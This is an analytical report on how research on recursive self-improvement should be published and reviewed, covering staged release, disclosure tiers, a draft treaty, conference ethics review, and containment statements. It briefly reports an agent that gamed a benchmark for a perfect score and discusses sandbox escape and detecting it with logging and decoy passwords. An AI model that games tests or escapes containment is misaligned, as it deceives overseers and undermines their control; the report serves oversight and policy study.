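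GPT-2 was unusually easy to release in stages because a smaller model is a weaker version of the same product. Self-improvement techniques have no equivalent smaller version. A paper either explains how the loop chooses which agents to build on or omits it, and a reader who knows the rule can apply it with any model. Authors would have to release parts of the work separately instead, perhaps publishing the scores first, then the best agent, then the logs, and finally the working loop.

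### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The argument over GPT-2 led the Partnership on AI to study how the field should publish risky work. The Partnership made six recommendations in a 2021 white paper. Broadly, it advised individual researchers to say more in their papers about likely consequences. It advised research leaders to consider these consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who spot harms. It advised conferences and journals to make likely consequences part of peer review and to set up a separate process to evaluate papers by risk.

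The Partnership on AI's project overview is more specific about release and describes several ways to delay it. The table shows how these would apply to a hypothetical team with a new self-improvement loop.

| Strategy | When the authors release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Once protective measures are in place | The team waits until its default sandbox has passed an outside test |
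| Staged release | In steps, watching what happens after each | Scores in March, the best agent in June, the loop in December |
| Evented release | When something outside the project happens | The team publishes when another group is about to publish a similar loop |
| Timed release | On a date announced in advance | The team promises the code in six months |
| Periodic evaluation | After a review on an announced date, if the answer is yes | The team reconsiders every six months and explains its decision |

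Authors can also vary what they release and to whom. They might describe an insight without its most sensitive details, or share code that runs on one graphics processor but not the version that scales to hundreds. They could let people use a system through a web service, give it only to approved researchers, or attach a licence that limits its use. The Partnership on AI still thinks publishing as openly as possible is the responsible choice in most cases.

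Staging or withholding methods can go wrong in several ways. A company might delay its release while a competitor launches a similar system without safeguards. A student might reconstruct a withheld method from the parts that the authors considered harmless. A conference could reject a paper because its authors withheld data they were required to publish. A company could also call its policy responsible when its real aim is to protect its intellectual property.

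Researchers have a more personal reason to publish quickly, since somebody else might otherwise get the credit. The Partnership on AI suggests that authors publish a cryptographic hash of their paper, a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but anyone can later check that the paper matches it, so the authors can prove they had the result by the date they published the hash. Alternatively, a journal could hold the paper and confirm its date. The organisation also sketches a rough procedure in which authors tell reviewers at submission that they might want a delay. If the venue accepts the paper, they could ask it to wait until a set date and withdraw the paper if it refuses. They could also list the accepted but unpublished paper in a log to show employers.

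The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) submitted advice to the project after two workshops in May 2020. It recommended expert panels to help with publication decisions, and a record of papers that venues had rejected for risk, listing each paper's subfield and its authors' institutions. Reviewers would demand more from papers they judged riskier. The institute also wanted authors to write down the results they expected, including social effects, before starting the research.

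Such a record would be useful for RSI, because nobody can now say how many self-improvement papers a venue has rejected or why. But the institute was not arguing for secrecy. It noted that cryptographers share their systems so that as many people as possible can look for flaws, and it worried that machine learning models had weaknesses that would go unnoticed without similar openness. It also warned that impact statements would do more harm than good if they became an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

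### Three tiers for NeurIPS

Two proposals from 2026 set out procedures for partial release. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) complain that companies publish least about the claims that matter most. A paper on image recognition usually comes with code and a fixed test set, while a company's statement that its model gives no dangerous help with weapons often comes with a prose summary.

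Their scheme applies when authors claim that a powerful general-purpose model is safe enough, or that its risks are under control. Authors would list each such claim, say exactly which system they tested and under what conditions, and assign the claim to one of three tiers. In the public tier, they release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version so that anyone can rerun the test. In the controlled tier, used when release would create a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine these items, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for each omission. The restricted tier is for claims that can't be reviewed even confidentially. Authors can still mention these claims as context, but can't use them to argue that a model is safe to release.

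NeurIPS would introduce this over three years. It would first add five questions to its checklist, which needs no new panel. The next year it would try the confidential panel on at most five papers. The panel would have five to seven members from universities and national AI safety institutes, none with recent ties to the authors. In the third year it would label every accepted paper that makes a safety claim to show whether outsiders can check the claim publicly, a panel has checked it, or nobody has. Authors who claimed in bad faith that they needed secrecy would face rejection.

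The scheme was not designed for self-improvement methods. Most papers on self-modifying agents report how much the agents improved and don't claim that any powerful model is safe, so the scheme would not apply to them. It would apply to a paper that reports any test of whether a model can copy itself, attack computers autonomously, deceive strategically or help with weapons. The authors count such papers as in scope whatever the test found, partly so that researchers can't avoid the scheme by not claiming to have found anything.

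### A ladder with delayed release

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for research on whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. At the first level, authors publish everything the law allows. At the second, they redact sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks. At the third, they share sensitive material only with approved outsiders who try to replicate or break the result. At the fourth, they announce that the material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

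Navaie compares this to drug companies publishing trial protocols and side-effect records but not how they make the drug. Readers need the evidence for a claim, which doesn't always include how the product is made.

A committee of at least three people decides on each restriction, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. They record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, what could reduce it, which level applies, and when they will review the decision. A public log lists the committee members and the kinds of material they withheld, without revealing the content. Anyone can challenge a restriction, and a committee with at least half new members then reviews it again.

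Navaie's proposal addresses a weakness in the Partnership on AI's menu of release strategies, which leaves the choice to authors and gives readers no way to tell whether they chose out of caution or convenience. Authors who sign a threat model can be publicly shown to be wrong. But the lead researcher sits on the committee that decides about their own work, and a company's safety team can replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary. Navaie still requires a named outside reviewer for claims about reducing catastrophic risk, and a standing body with recorded minutes for claims used to justify deployment.

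### A self-improvement method under both schemes

Suppose a university team invents a rule for choosing which agent to modify next, and the rule lets a self-improvement loop reach the usual scores with a quarter of the computing power. The team also tests whether its agents try to copy themselves to other machines and reports that they don't. It is willing to publish the scores but worries about publishing the rule.

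The NeurIPS scheme strictly covers only the claim about copying. The team would have to justify withholding its copying tests, but it could publish the rule itself with no extra check. Navaie's ladder doesn't strictly apply to the rule either, because the rule isn't a claim about safety. The table therefore extends both schemes to the whole method, as their supporters might.

| Option | The public sees | Reviewers see | Nobody outside the team sees |
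|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, under either scheme | The rule, code, best agent and logs | The same | Nothing |
| NeurIPS scheme, controlled tier | A summary of the method and results, the reasons for each omission, and the panel's statement | The panel sees the rule, code, agent and logs. Ordinary reviewers see the public version. | Nothing that the claims depend on |
| NeurIPS scheme, restricted tier | A weakened claim and the reasons for secrecy | The same | The rule, code, agent and logs |
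| Ladder, redacted | The paper and code without the rule, and a logged reason | The same | The rule |
| Ladder, controlled access | The paper without the rule, aggregate scores and a log entry | Approved replicators see the rule and code. Ordinary reviewers see the public version. | Nothing that replicators need |
| Ladder, delayed release | That a cheaper loop exists, why the team is waiting and when it will reconsider | The same, until release | The rule and code, until release |

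If the team delays release but announces that a loop can run on a quarter of the computing power, other groups learn that a better rule exists and is worth looking for. The Partnership on AI warns that merely announcing a new capability could sometimes be dangerous, and news of an efficiency gain might start such a search. The team could avoid this by announcing only that it has withheld a method, but then readers would learn almost nothing from the log entry.

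Controlled access looks better for this team. An outside group could run the loop, compare it with random choice and confirm the saving without the rule becoming public. Under the NeurIPS scheme, a single expert reviewer could approve material with no dangerous content, but the tests of self-copying would go to the full panel. With five places a year, the panel could handle only a few of the self-improvement papers that a single workshop now accepts.

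The two schemes are also of limited use for this view because Vishwarupe and colleagues and Navaie both treat openness as normal and require authors to justify secrecy but not publication. If the team weren't worried about its rule, neither scheme would lead anyone else to hold it back. A venue that wanted to withhold self-improvement methods would have to add a check that let reviewers ask for a delay the authors didn't want.

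### What companies already withhold

Companies already withhold a lot of research, though often for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder for researchers to get approval to publish. The newspaper mainly described the changes as a way to protect the company's lead over competitors. To outsiders, this looks much like a safety delay, except that no log lists which papers are delayed or why.

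Vishwarupe and colleagues collect evidence that what companies do publish is often hard to check. Developers averaged 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a measure of how much they disclose. Six major developers scored zero on basic information about their models. Companies rarely publish the protocols of outside tests for dangerous capabilities, or the reward models they use in safety training.

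Vishwarupe and colleagues regard Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure for Claude Mythos Preview as the most cooperative they could find, but it still left gaps. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and two outside bodies evaluated the model. However, Anthropic blacked out key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues also credit Anthropic with using a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents in one evaluation so that others could repeat it. This suggests that some of the gaps exist out of habit rather than because disclosure would be dangerous.

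Companies also publish results without the method behind them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests keep the best versions. The company released a technical report and some of the discoveries, but not the code, and planned early access for selected academics. One discovery was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard recursive method needs 49. Another sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on, and the company said this cut training time by 1%.

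### Judging what reviewers cannot see

A mathematician can check the 48 multiplications in AlphaEvolve's matrix result by hand or with a short program, even if Google withholds the method. Nobody outside Google can check the reported 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, which is the claim that bears on self-improvement.

The main objection to withholding is that reviewers can't assess a method they haven't seen, and a venue that accepts the paper anyway lends its reputation to an unverified claim. The risk is especially high with self-improvement, because agents can score well by gaming the test. One agent in a side experiment of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score this way, and someone who saw only the score would have believed it. Independent checking is scarce even when authors are free to share. Navaie looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave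 as intended, and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. The sample is small enough that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified all the papers himself.

Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that authors should narrow a claim to what others can check. This works quite well for some of the imaginary team's claims. If the team releases its best agent but not the rule, outsiders can run the agent and confirm its scores, so the team can say that this agent solves a certain share of the benchmark. It can't say that its rule found the agent with a quarter of the computing power, because nobody else can repeat the search. An approved replicator could support that claim by running both versions and reporting how much computing power each used.

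The reply is much harder to accept for authors whose contribution is the method. A paper about a search rule has little left to report if it can't describe the rule or claim that it works. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this for safety claims, and say that a paper whose main result depends on restricted material doesn't belong at NeurIPS as an empirical study. Complete secrecy would in practice leave the team with a blog post or company announcement instead of a conference paper. Some people might welcome having fewer self-improvement methods in print, but the claims would move to places where they are checked even less.

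Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider whether strict rules would drive companies away from conferences. They answer that companies still want the credibility of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to show its evidence even to a confidential panel. This is plausible for a company defending its safety record, since regulators may want to see reviewed evidence. A company with an efficient self-improvement loop has less to gain from peer review, because it can benefit from the loop without publishing.

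Few people are qualified to serve on confidential panels that judge this material, and many of them have worked with the companies whose papers they would read. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest fixed terms, logs of who looked at what, and a rule that members step aside if they have worked with the authors in the past five years. In a field this small, the last rule might leave some papers with almost no eligible reviewers.

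### Structured access to AI scientists

Outsiders might also check a system through structured access, in which approved people use or inspect it without getting its code or weights. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, for example, proposes monitored cloud services for AI scientists doing sensitive research. If someone tried to gain access without permission or showed dangerous intent, the operator would cut off the account at once and trace the request to the person and institution responsible.

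The researchers focus on computing power because, unlike code and data, it isn't easy to copy. AI scientists need large amounts of it, and only a small number of providers supply it. A provider could refuse to run an unapproved system even if someone had a copy of it.

This would suit a large system like AlphaEvolve, where a company already runs the models, better than a published self-improvement loop. Fan and colleagues made their largest gains from self-edited weights in a few hours on one graphics processor, and a loop that only rewrites its harness needs no special hardware, only access to somebody else's language model. In such cases the companies that sell this access are better placed to act than the owners of data centres. They can see when a customer's agent is repeatedly rewriting its own tools, and Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 suggest that they can also make a model less useful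 for this. Companies do not have this control over models they have released openly.

Under structured access, a laboratory publishing a risky self-improvement loop would put it on a monitored server instead of GitHub and let other laboratories apply to use it. Somebody would have to pay for the server, vet the applicants and read the logs for years after the paper came out, and university groups rarely have money for that. The researchers cite as precedents the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed limits on genetic engineering experiments, and the dispute over bird flu research that began in 2011. They conclude that publishing and peer review need rethinking, but do not say how a venue should handle a paper whose system only approved people can use.

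Biology has a mixed record on withholding risky research. The Partnership on AI recounts that *Nature* considered cutting parts of a paper on bird flu that spreads between mammals, and that in 2018 another journal published the synthesis of horsepox even though microbiologists feared it could help someone bring back smallpox. Decades after Asilomar, biologists still decide such cases one at a time.

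### A ban on sharing the research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, has made proposals that go much further than any conference rule. Its Technical Governance Team has drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents an early version in response to people, including members of Congress, who had asked what laws would help, and says that its writers are not policy experts.

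The research rules in *Article VIII* of that version cover improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, training across many locations or on ordinary hardware, new kinds of AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. An international body would classify this research as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to review by the body. They would prohibit banned research and agree not to share it. The draft lists "publishing" and "teaching" as forms of sharing, so a professor could break the rules by posting a preprint or giving a lecture on it.

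The team published a revised draft in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's restrictions include training methods that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power required. No country could conduct, assist, encourage or share prohibited research. Work without these properties would stay legal, as would narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Each government would set up or empower an agency to enforce the rules at home, and whistleblowers would have protected ways to report violations.

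Which self-improvement papers a restriction would cover depends on how it defines the restricted methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes architectures, training algorithms and the generation of training data in its definition of methods used to create frontier models, but excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and updates its weights, fits this definition. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents apparently don't, because they keep the model frozen and rewrite the code around it, although their gains carry over most easily to newer models.

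The gap could be closed later, because the draft lets its technical body update the definitions. The draft's first article also bars countries from permitting activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and a strict government could read this as covering self-modifying agents.

The draft's limits on research would matter more for these papers than its limits on computing power, which make up most of the text. Governments would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 is estimated to have taken. They would also move clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000, into monitored facilities. A well-funded university laboratory has about that many chips, and most published self-improvement loops run on far fewer, with the model on a company's servers. Stopping these methods from spreading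 would therefore depend mainly on the rule on sharing research.

The main legal precedent for withholding research is the American doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, with no official decision needed. The doctrine comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that companies could build civilian reactors. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates free speech. The precedent shows that such a measure can be adopted, which doesn't mean it will work.

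Unlike voluntary withholding, a ban like the one in MIRI's draft would also restrict companies' research. At least in countries that sign, this mostly answers the argument by supporters of openness that if universities stop publishing, companies will carry on in private and outsiders will know less. The ban could also cut off safety researchers from the systems they want to study, although the draft allows some specialised training runs for safety.

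Someone would still have to decide which papers count as dangerous. A method that makes agents better at fixing software may also make them better at modifying themselves, and its authors may not know which effect matters more. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher who worked on the proposal acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify, particularly because benign and dangerous AI work can look alike. Inspectors can count chips from outside a building, but they would have to read and understand a method to know whether it was banned.

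## Can peer review identify risky papers and change them?

Like MIRI's inspectors, reviewers would have to recognise self-improvement papers before a conference could question, delay or refuse them. The main conferences don't sort submissions this way, so nobody has measured how well reviewers would recognise these papers. The indirect evidence comes from attempts to map the self-improvement literature, and from conferences that have flagged papers for other ethical reasons since 2020.

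### Sorting 1,250 papers

For their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues searched arXiv for papers from 2024 to 2026 in seven lines of work, including self-modifying agents, automated AI research and training on self-generated data. They kept 871 papers after removing off-topic results, then added 379 on topics the first search had covered poorly, such as self-play, in which a model sets its own training problems, and methods for judging a model's output.

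They classified each paper first by what the system improves.

| What the system improves | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour while in use | 393 | An agent that rewrites its own harness |
| Its weights, in a training phase | 340 | A model that trains on its own correct answers |
| The evaluator that scores it | 318 | Research agents that revise the criteria for grading their reports |
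| The research process | 139 | The AI Scientist, AlphaEvolve |
| Nothing directly (theory, limits and safety) | 60 | Work on how far RSI could go |

Their other axis is how closed the loop is, meaning who checks an improvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, an automatic score decides, and people audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system produces, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review. Most of the literature is on human-on-the-loop systems. Closed loops are rare everywhere, and rarest in automated research. Chen and colleagues worry most about a closed loop that also improves its own evaluator, because such a system rewrites its own definition of "better". A few projects are moving that way, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves agents together with the tests that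 judge them.

Chen and colleagues sorted papers mostly by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, and one person did the classifying and correcting. The rules moved 89 of the first 871 papers out of the category that the search had suggested, and the team caught three more errors while writing. About 54 of the 379 added papers are only loosely on topic but remain in the totals. A conference that sorted submissions this way could accept that error rate if the only consequence were an extra question on a form. It would probably do worse than the survey, though, because authors who expected a delay would have a reason to avoid the search terms, unlike the people who wrote these 1,250 abstracts.

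The class is also large. The first search, which favoured recent work, found a handful of papers per quarter in early 2024 and about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. That is roughly as many as NeurIPS flagged for ethics review on all subjects in 2023. These papers are spread over many venues, so no single conference would get them all.

More fundamentally, neither axis measures danger. Chen and colleagues find the clearest safety problems in work on skill libraries, collections of reusable procedures that agents write and share. A team can undo a bad change to a model's weights, but a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads to other agents. These papers are not especially recursive, so a reviewer looking for RSI might pass over them. The degree of loop closure also depends on how people ran a system, and others may run it differently, for example by downloading a human-on-the-loop agent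 and no longer auditing it.

### Weak and strong recursion

The Hyperdimensional essay "Iron Makes Iron" offers a simpler division, into weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps to make better versions of itself, which the essay regards as the normal course of technology. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried materials to build more railways. In strong recursion, a technology develops its own successor, which the essay says has no known historical precedent. Even people don't qualify, since each generation adds to what the next one knows but does not design better brains for its children.

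The essayist supports laws and norms to keep people in control of AI development. These would rule out strong recursion without human oversight, but the essayist opposes banning the weak kind. To tell which kind is under way, the essayist asks who specifies the tasks. METR measured Anthropic's progress on "well-specified tasks", and the essayist suspects that human researchers usually specified them, following goals set by human managers. METR is confident that larger training runs do not explain the speed-up. The essayist replies that Anthropic has also spent far more on running its models, which now do much of the coding, experiment design and data generation, so the loop still depends on how much money people put into it.

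Asking who sets the tasks works reasonably well for a company that has let outsiders inspect it. But it distinguishes very few papers from one another, because people chose the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and SEAL.

### Two definitions and four cases

A conference could still turn the essayist's distinction into a rule. A broad definition would cover any paper in which AI is a key input into making a better AI system, while a narrow one would cover only papers in which an AI system plans and carries out the development of its successor. The table applies both definitions to four kinds of work, assuming that a conference wants to examine autonomous agents more closely and leave routine training alone.

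| Case | Worth a closer look? | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search | No | Often covered: false positive | Not covered |
| A model trained on its own outputs | Rarely | Covered: usually a false positive | Not covered |
| An agent that edits its own code | Yes | Covered | Not covered: miss |
| A fully automated research loop | Yes | Covered if it studies AI | Covered only if it builds its own successor: likely miss |

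In hyperparameter search, a program tries different training settings, such as how large a step the model takes after each mistake, and keeps the ones that score best. Researchers often use a small learned model to choose which settings to try next, so AI is helping to build better AI. A rule that covers hyperparameter search would therefore apply to a good part of the field.

Training a model on its own outputs is easier to recognise as self-improvement. In the standard recipe, called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, the model trains on those, and the process repeats. According to Chen and colleagues, such training loops are the closest thing the field has to an industrial standard. They often fail because the model's performance collapses, which wastes the researchers' time but harms nobody else. A team that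 used the recipe to make a model better at breaking into computers would deserve attention because of the skill, not the recipe.

The narrow definition wrongly excludes the Darwin Gödel Machine, the paper most people would name if asked for an example of a self-modifying agent. People wrote its outer program and chose its benchmarks, and a company built its language model, so it doesn't develop its own successor in the essayist's sense.

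The automated research loop is the hardest case. The AI Scientist ran its own experiments and wrote them up, but its results did not go into building a better AI Scientist, so the narrow definition excludes it. The broad definition includes it, along with much that nobody would think to check. For example, Chen and colleagues report that engineers have since applied AlphaEvolve's approach to the layout of data-centre software and to encryption code for Google's AI chips. Chen and colleagues see this as AI output feeding back into AI infrastructure, but a reviewer would probably see two ordinary engineering papers. A loop that did build its own successor would meet both definitions, but a company would most likely run it, and outsiders would learn about it only if the company published the work.

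Requiring a closed loop looks like a sensible compromise until one applies it to hyperparameter search, where no person reviews each setting either.

A rule could instead depend on what the system does. Supporters of containment reporting could ask for a statement whenever a system runs code that a model wrote or changes a model's weights without a person choosing each change. The condition about weights is too broad, since nobody chooses each change in ordinary training. The condition about code works better because it excludes hyperparameter search and most self-training but includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, the AI Scientist and the model that edited its own weights through a Python session. It also excludes SEAL, which writes only data and settings, but SEAL has little opportunity to run away. It would wrongly flag the many papers that test language models on programming tasks, though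 a line or two about the container would be enough to comply.

This rule flags papers where something could have gone wrong in the laboratory, but not methods that would be dangerous to publish. It would miss a purely theoretical paper on how to make self-improvement loops ten times cheaper, because the work would not involve running any code.

### The 2020 impact statements

Even if reviewers identified the right papers, asking for an impact statement might not change anything. NeurIPS asked for one with every submission in 2020. Its call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, required authors to discuss the "potential broader impact" of their work, including ethical aspects and both good and bad consequences. It also warned that NeurIPS might reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality,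 but the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely for the content of its impact statement.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) surveyed researchers who had submitted papers. More than 75% of respondents believed that broader impact statements played no part in decisions, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. These beliefs may have been wrong, but authors who think nobody will weigh a statement have little reason to change an experiment because of it.

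Nanayakkara and colleagues then read a sample of 300 statements and sorted them by theme, looking at whether the consequences were good or bad, how specific the authors were and how certain they sounded. The areas of impact included privacy, labour, the environment, efficiency and robustness, and some authors recommended ways to reduce harm. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) and recorded the type and location of the authors' institutions, so that others could compare how seriously different subject areas, regions and kinds of institution had engaged with the task.

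Both groups worked from finished statements, so they could describe what authors chose to discuss but not whether the discussion had changed the research. Testing that would require comparing early drafts with final ones, or papers from similar groups with and without the requirement.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year. From 2021 it encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts, gave them examples of possible harms, and required a checklist that also covered reproducibility and transparency. A checklist makes omissions easy to spot, but *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that ethics reviewers found it hard to judge whether authors had thought about a problem without reading the whole paper, which they had little time to do.

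### What ethics reviewers flagged

The better evidence that scrutiny changes papers comes from ethics review, which NeurIPS also introduced in 2020. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces the organisers' account of the pilot. The organisers sent ethics reviewers only the thirteen flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Some had to rewrite their impact sections thoroughly, and others had to make changes such as removing problematic datasets. The blogger added that he could not tell what criteria the organisers had used to reject the four.

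The table gives the figures from NeurIPS's yearly accounts. A dash means that the account has no figure.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 13 reviewed | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.37%) | – | – |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.77%) | – | – |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.48%) | – | – |
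| 2025 | 21,575 | – | – | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 2021 chairs sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, however poor its technical reviews. The 2022 figures come from NeurIPS (2023) and differ from the original count of 419 main-track papers and 81 datasets and benchmarks papers. The latest flag count is from NeurIPS (2024), which had 377 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers but not how many papers they received.

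Far fewer papers are changed or rejected on ethical grounds than are flagged. In 2021, the last year with complete figures for the main track, NeurIPS required changes to 3% of the flagged papers and rejected one, because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time. The datasets track also rejected a paper partly for ethical reasons. In 2022, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four dataset papers and left the decision to the track's organisers.

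In many cases where ethics reviewers found a problem, they recommended only that the authors discuss it in the paper. In others, according to Bengio and colleagues, they recommended further experiments, a different dataset or limits on the distribution of data and code. Authors responded to only 31% of the ethics reviews.

Other venues report similar effects. ICLR (2023) tried conditional acceptance on five papers. It prioritized papers with average scores above 4.5 out of 10 for ethics review, so a risky paper with weak technical reviews might not get one. At ACL in 2024, reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the ethics chairs decided that 75 needed a full review. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) also show how hard it is to track a paper after review. In ACL's review system, authors get their reviews before they choose a conference. Authors committed only seven of the 26 papers with serious ethical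 issues to ACL, which rejected four and accepted three after considering the authors' replies and senior area chairs' recommendations. The reports do not record what happened to the other 19, or whether ethics was the reason for the four rejections.

### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers flag papers inconsistently, which limits what the numbers above can show. In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 of these papers and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced less than one match on average, so the flags carried some information. Still, if one committee flagged a paper, the other had only about a 13% chance of flagging it too.

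The ethics reviewers disagreed too. Of the papers with two ethics reviews, 61% had at least one reviewer who saw no ethical issue. In 58% of those cases the other reviewer agreed, so neither reviewer saw an issue in about a third of the papers. Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers because they disliked how the results were presented. This may help explain why NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers and 25.6% of papers overall, even if the flag itself did not hurt their chances.

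Much of the confusion about ethics flags persisted. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing any area of concern, and that 103 of these had no apparent problem. Starting the following year, NeurIPS required reviewers to name an area. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* say that a "huge majority" of flags come without a justification, and that reviewers wrongly flag many papers for lacking a section on ethics.

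Reviewers also missed papers. In 2021 and 2022, NeurIPS organisers searched submissions by keyword and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. The 2021 search also found papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn. Searching works well for withdrawn datasets because they have names that can be listed, but there is no equivalent list for self-improvement techniques. Bengio and colleagues recommended automatic searches early in the process. A search for self-improvement papers would probably resemble the keyword rules in the 2026 survey and make similar errors.

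None of these figures shows how reviewers treat self-modifying agents, because no venue has counted them separately. The most common concerns at NeurIPS in 2023 were discrimination, with 122 papers, and privacy and security, with 91. The nearest precedent is probably security research. ACL's ethics committee named attacks on language models as one of its main themes in 2024, and recommended that authors tell companies about a vulnerability and give them a chance to fix it before publishing. Reviewers could apply that advice because computer security already had such a norm. Ethics reviewers have no comparable norm for papers on self-improving agents, and may well disagree about whether such a paper raises an issue at all.

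### ICML's hidden watermark

Conferences act much more decisively when they can see that someone has broken a rule. In March 2026, ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without considering their merits. The papers belonged to reviewers who had broken the rules on using language models (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). One version of the announcement gives the number of reviewers as 398 and another as 506.

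ICML's *LLM Policy* had two versions. The conservative one prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing, except for accidental use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. The permissive one allowed some uses, such as help with understanding a paper. ICML wanted to respect authors who did not want anyone to put their papers into a language model, and it based the two versions on surveys of the community in November 2025. To catch reviewers who broke the rules, it used a hidden watermark that left a recognisable trace in a review if the reviewer had relied on a language model.

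The penalty worked because many reviewers were also authors. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains that authors had to nominate a qualified "reciprocal" reviewer for each paper, and that ICML could reject all the papers of a reviewer who failed in their duties. For other kinds of abuse, such as prompt injection, ICML could reject every paper by anyone who co-authored the offending submission, including a group leader who knew nothing about the abuse. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* adds that the conference may give the names of people who broke its rules to other conferences and journals that ask for them.

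ICML thus rejected several hundred papers in a single round of enforcement, while NeurIPS's main track rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021. The two cases are not quite comparable, because ICML was punishing authors for how they had reviewed someone else's work, and their own papers may have been perfectly good. ICML had a clear rule, evidence that it had planted itself, and the power to withhold the acceptances that the offenders wanted. It did not have to judge the papers' content, weigh a risk or persuade a second expert. A conference that tried to reject dangerous self-improvement methods could also withhold acceptance, but it would lack a clear rule and planted evidence.

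### Would a breach of a containment rule be visible?

A containment statement would be easier to enforce than a judgment about danger, at least in part, because a conference can check whether the statement is there and whether it answers each question. NeurIPS already rejects papers that lack its checklist, and could do the same for papers that lack the statement.

Reviewers would have difficulty checking whether the statement is true. For comparison, ICLR said it would desk-reject papers submitted to its 2026 conference that did not disclose extensive use of language models. Careless use often leaves invented references and false claims that reviewers can find, but an agent's escape from its sandbox leaves no such evidence in the paper.

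Reviewers could compare some answers with the code. The NeurIPS handbook encourages authors to upload training and evaluation code with a list of dependencies, and reviewers must keep the code confidential. A reviewer could then check whether the harness starts a container, whether it blocks the network, and whether the agent can edit the file that sets the time limit. This would take someone who knows the tools an hour or two. But uploading code is optional, and authors may have tidied it since the experiments. The person who studied the AI Scientist's released code ran into this problem.

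Conferences have the most difficulty checking what happened during the runs. ICML could plant a watermark because it supplied the files that reviewers read, but authors run their agents on their own computers. To get comparable evidence, a conference would have to supply some of the equipment, such as a standard sandbox that records every attempted connection in a log the authors cannot alter. The sandbox could also contain a decoy password that alerts an outside server if anything tries to use it, a technique security teams already use against intruders. An agent's escape attempt might then leave evidence as clear as ICML's watermark.

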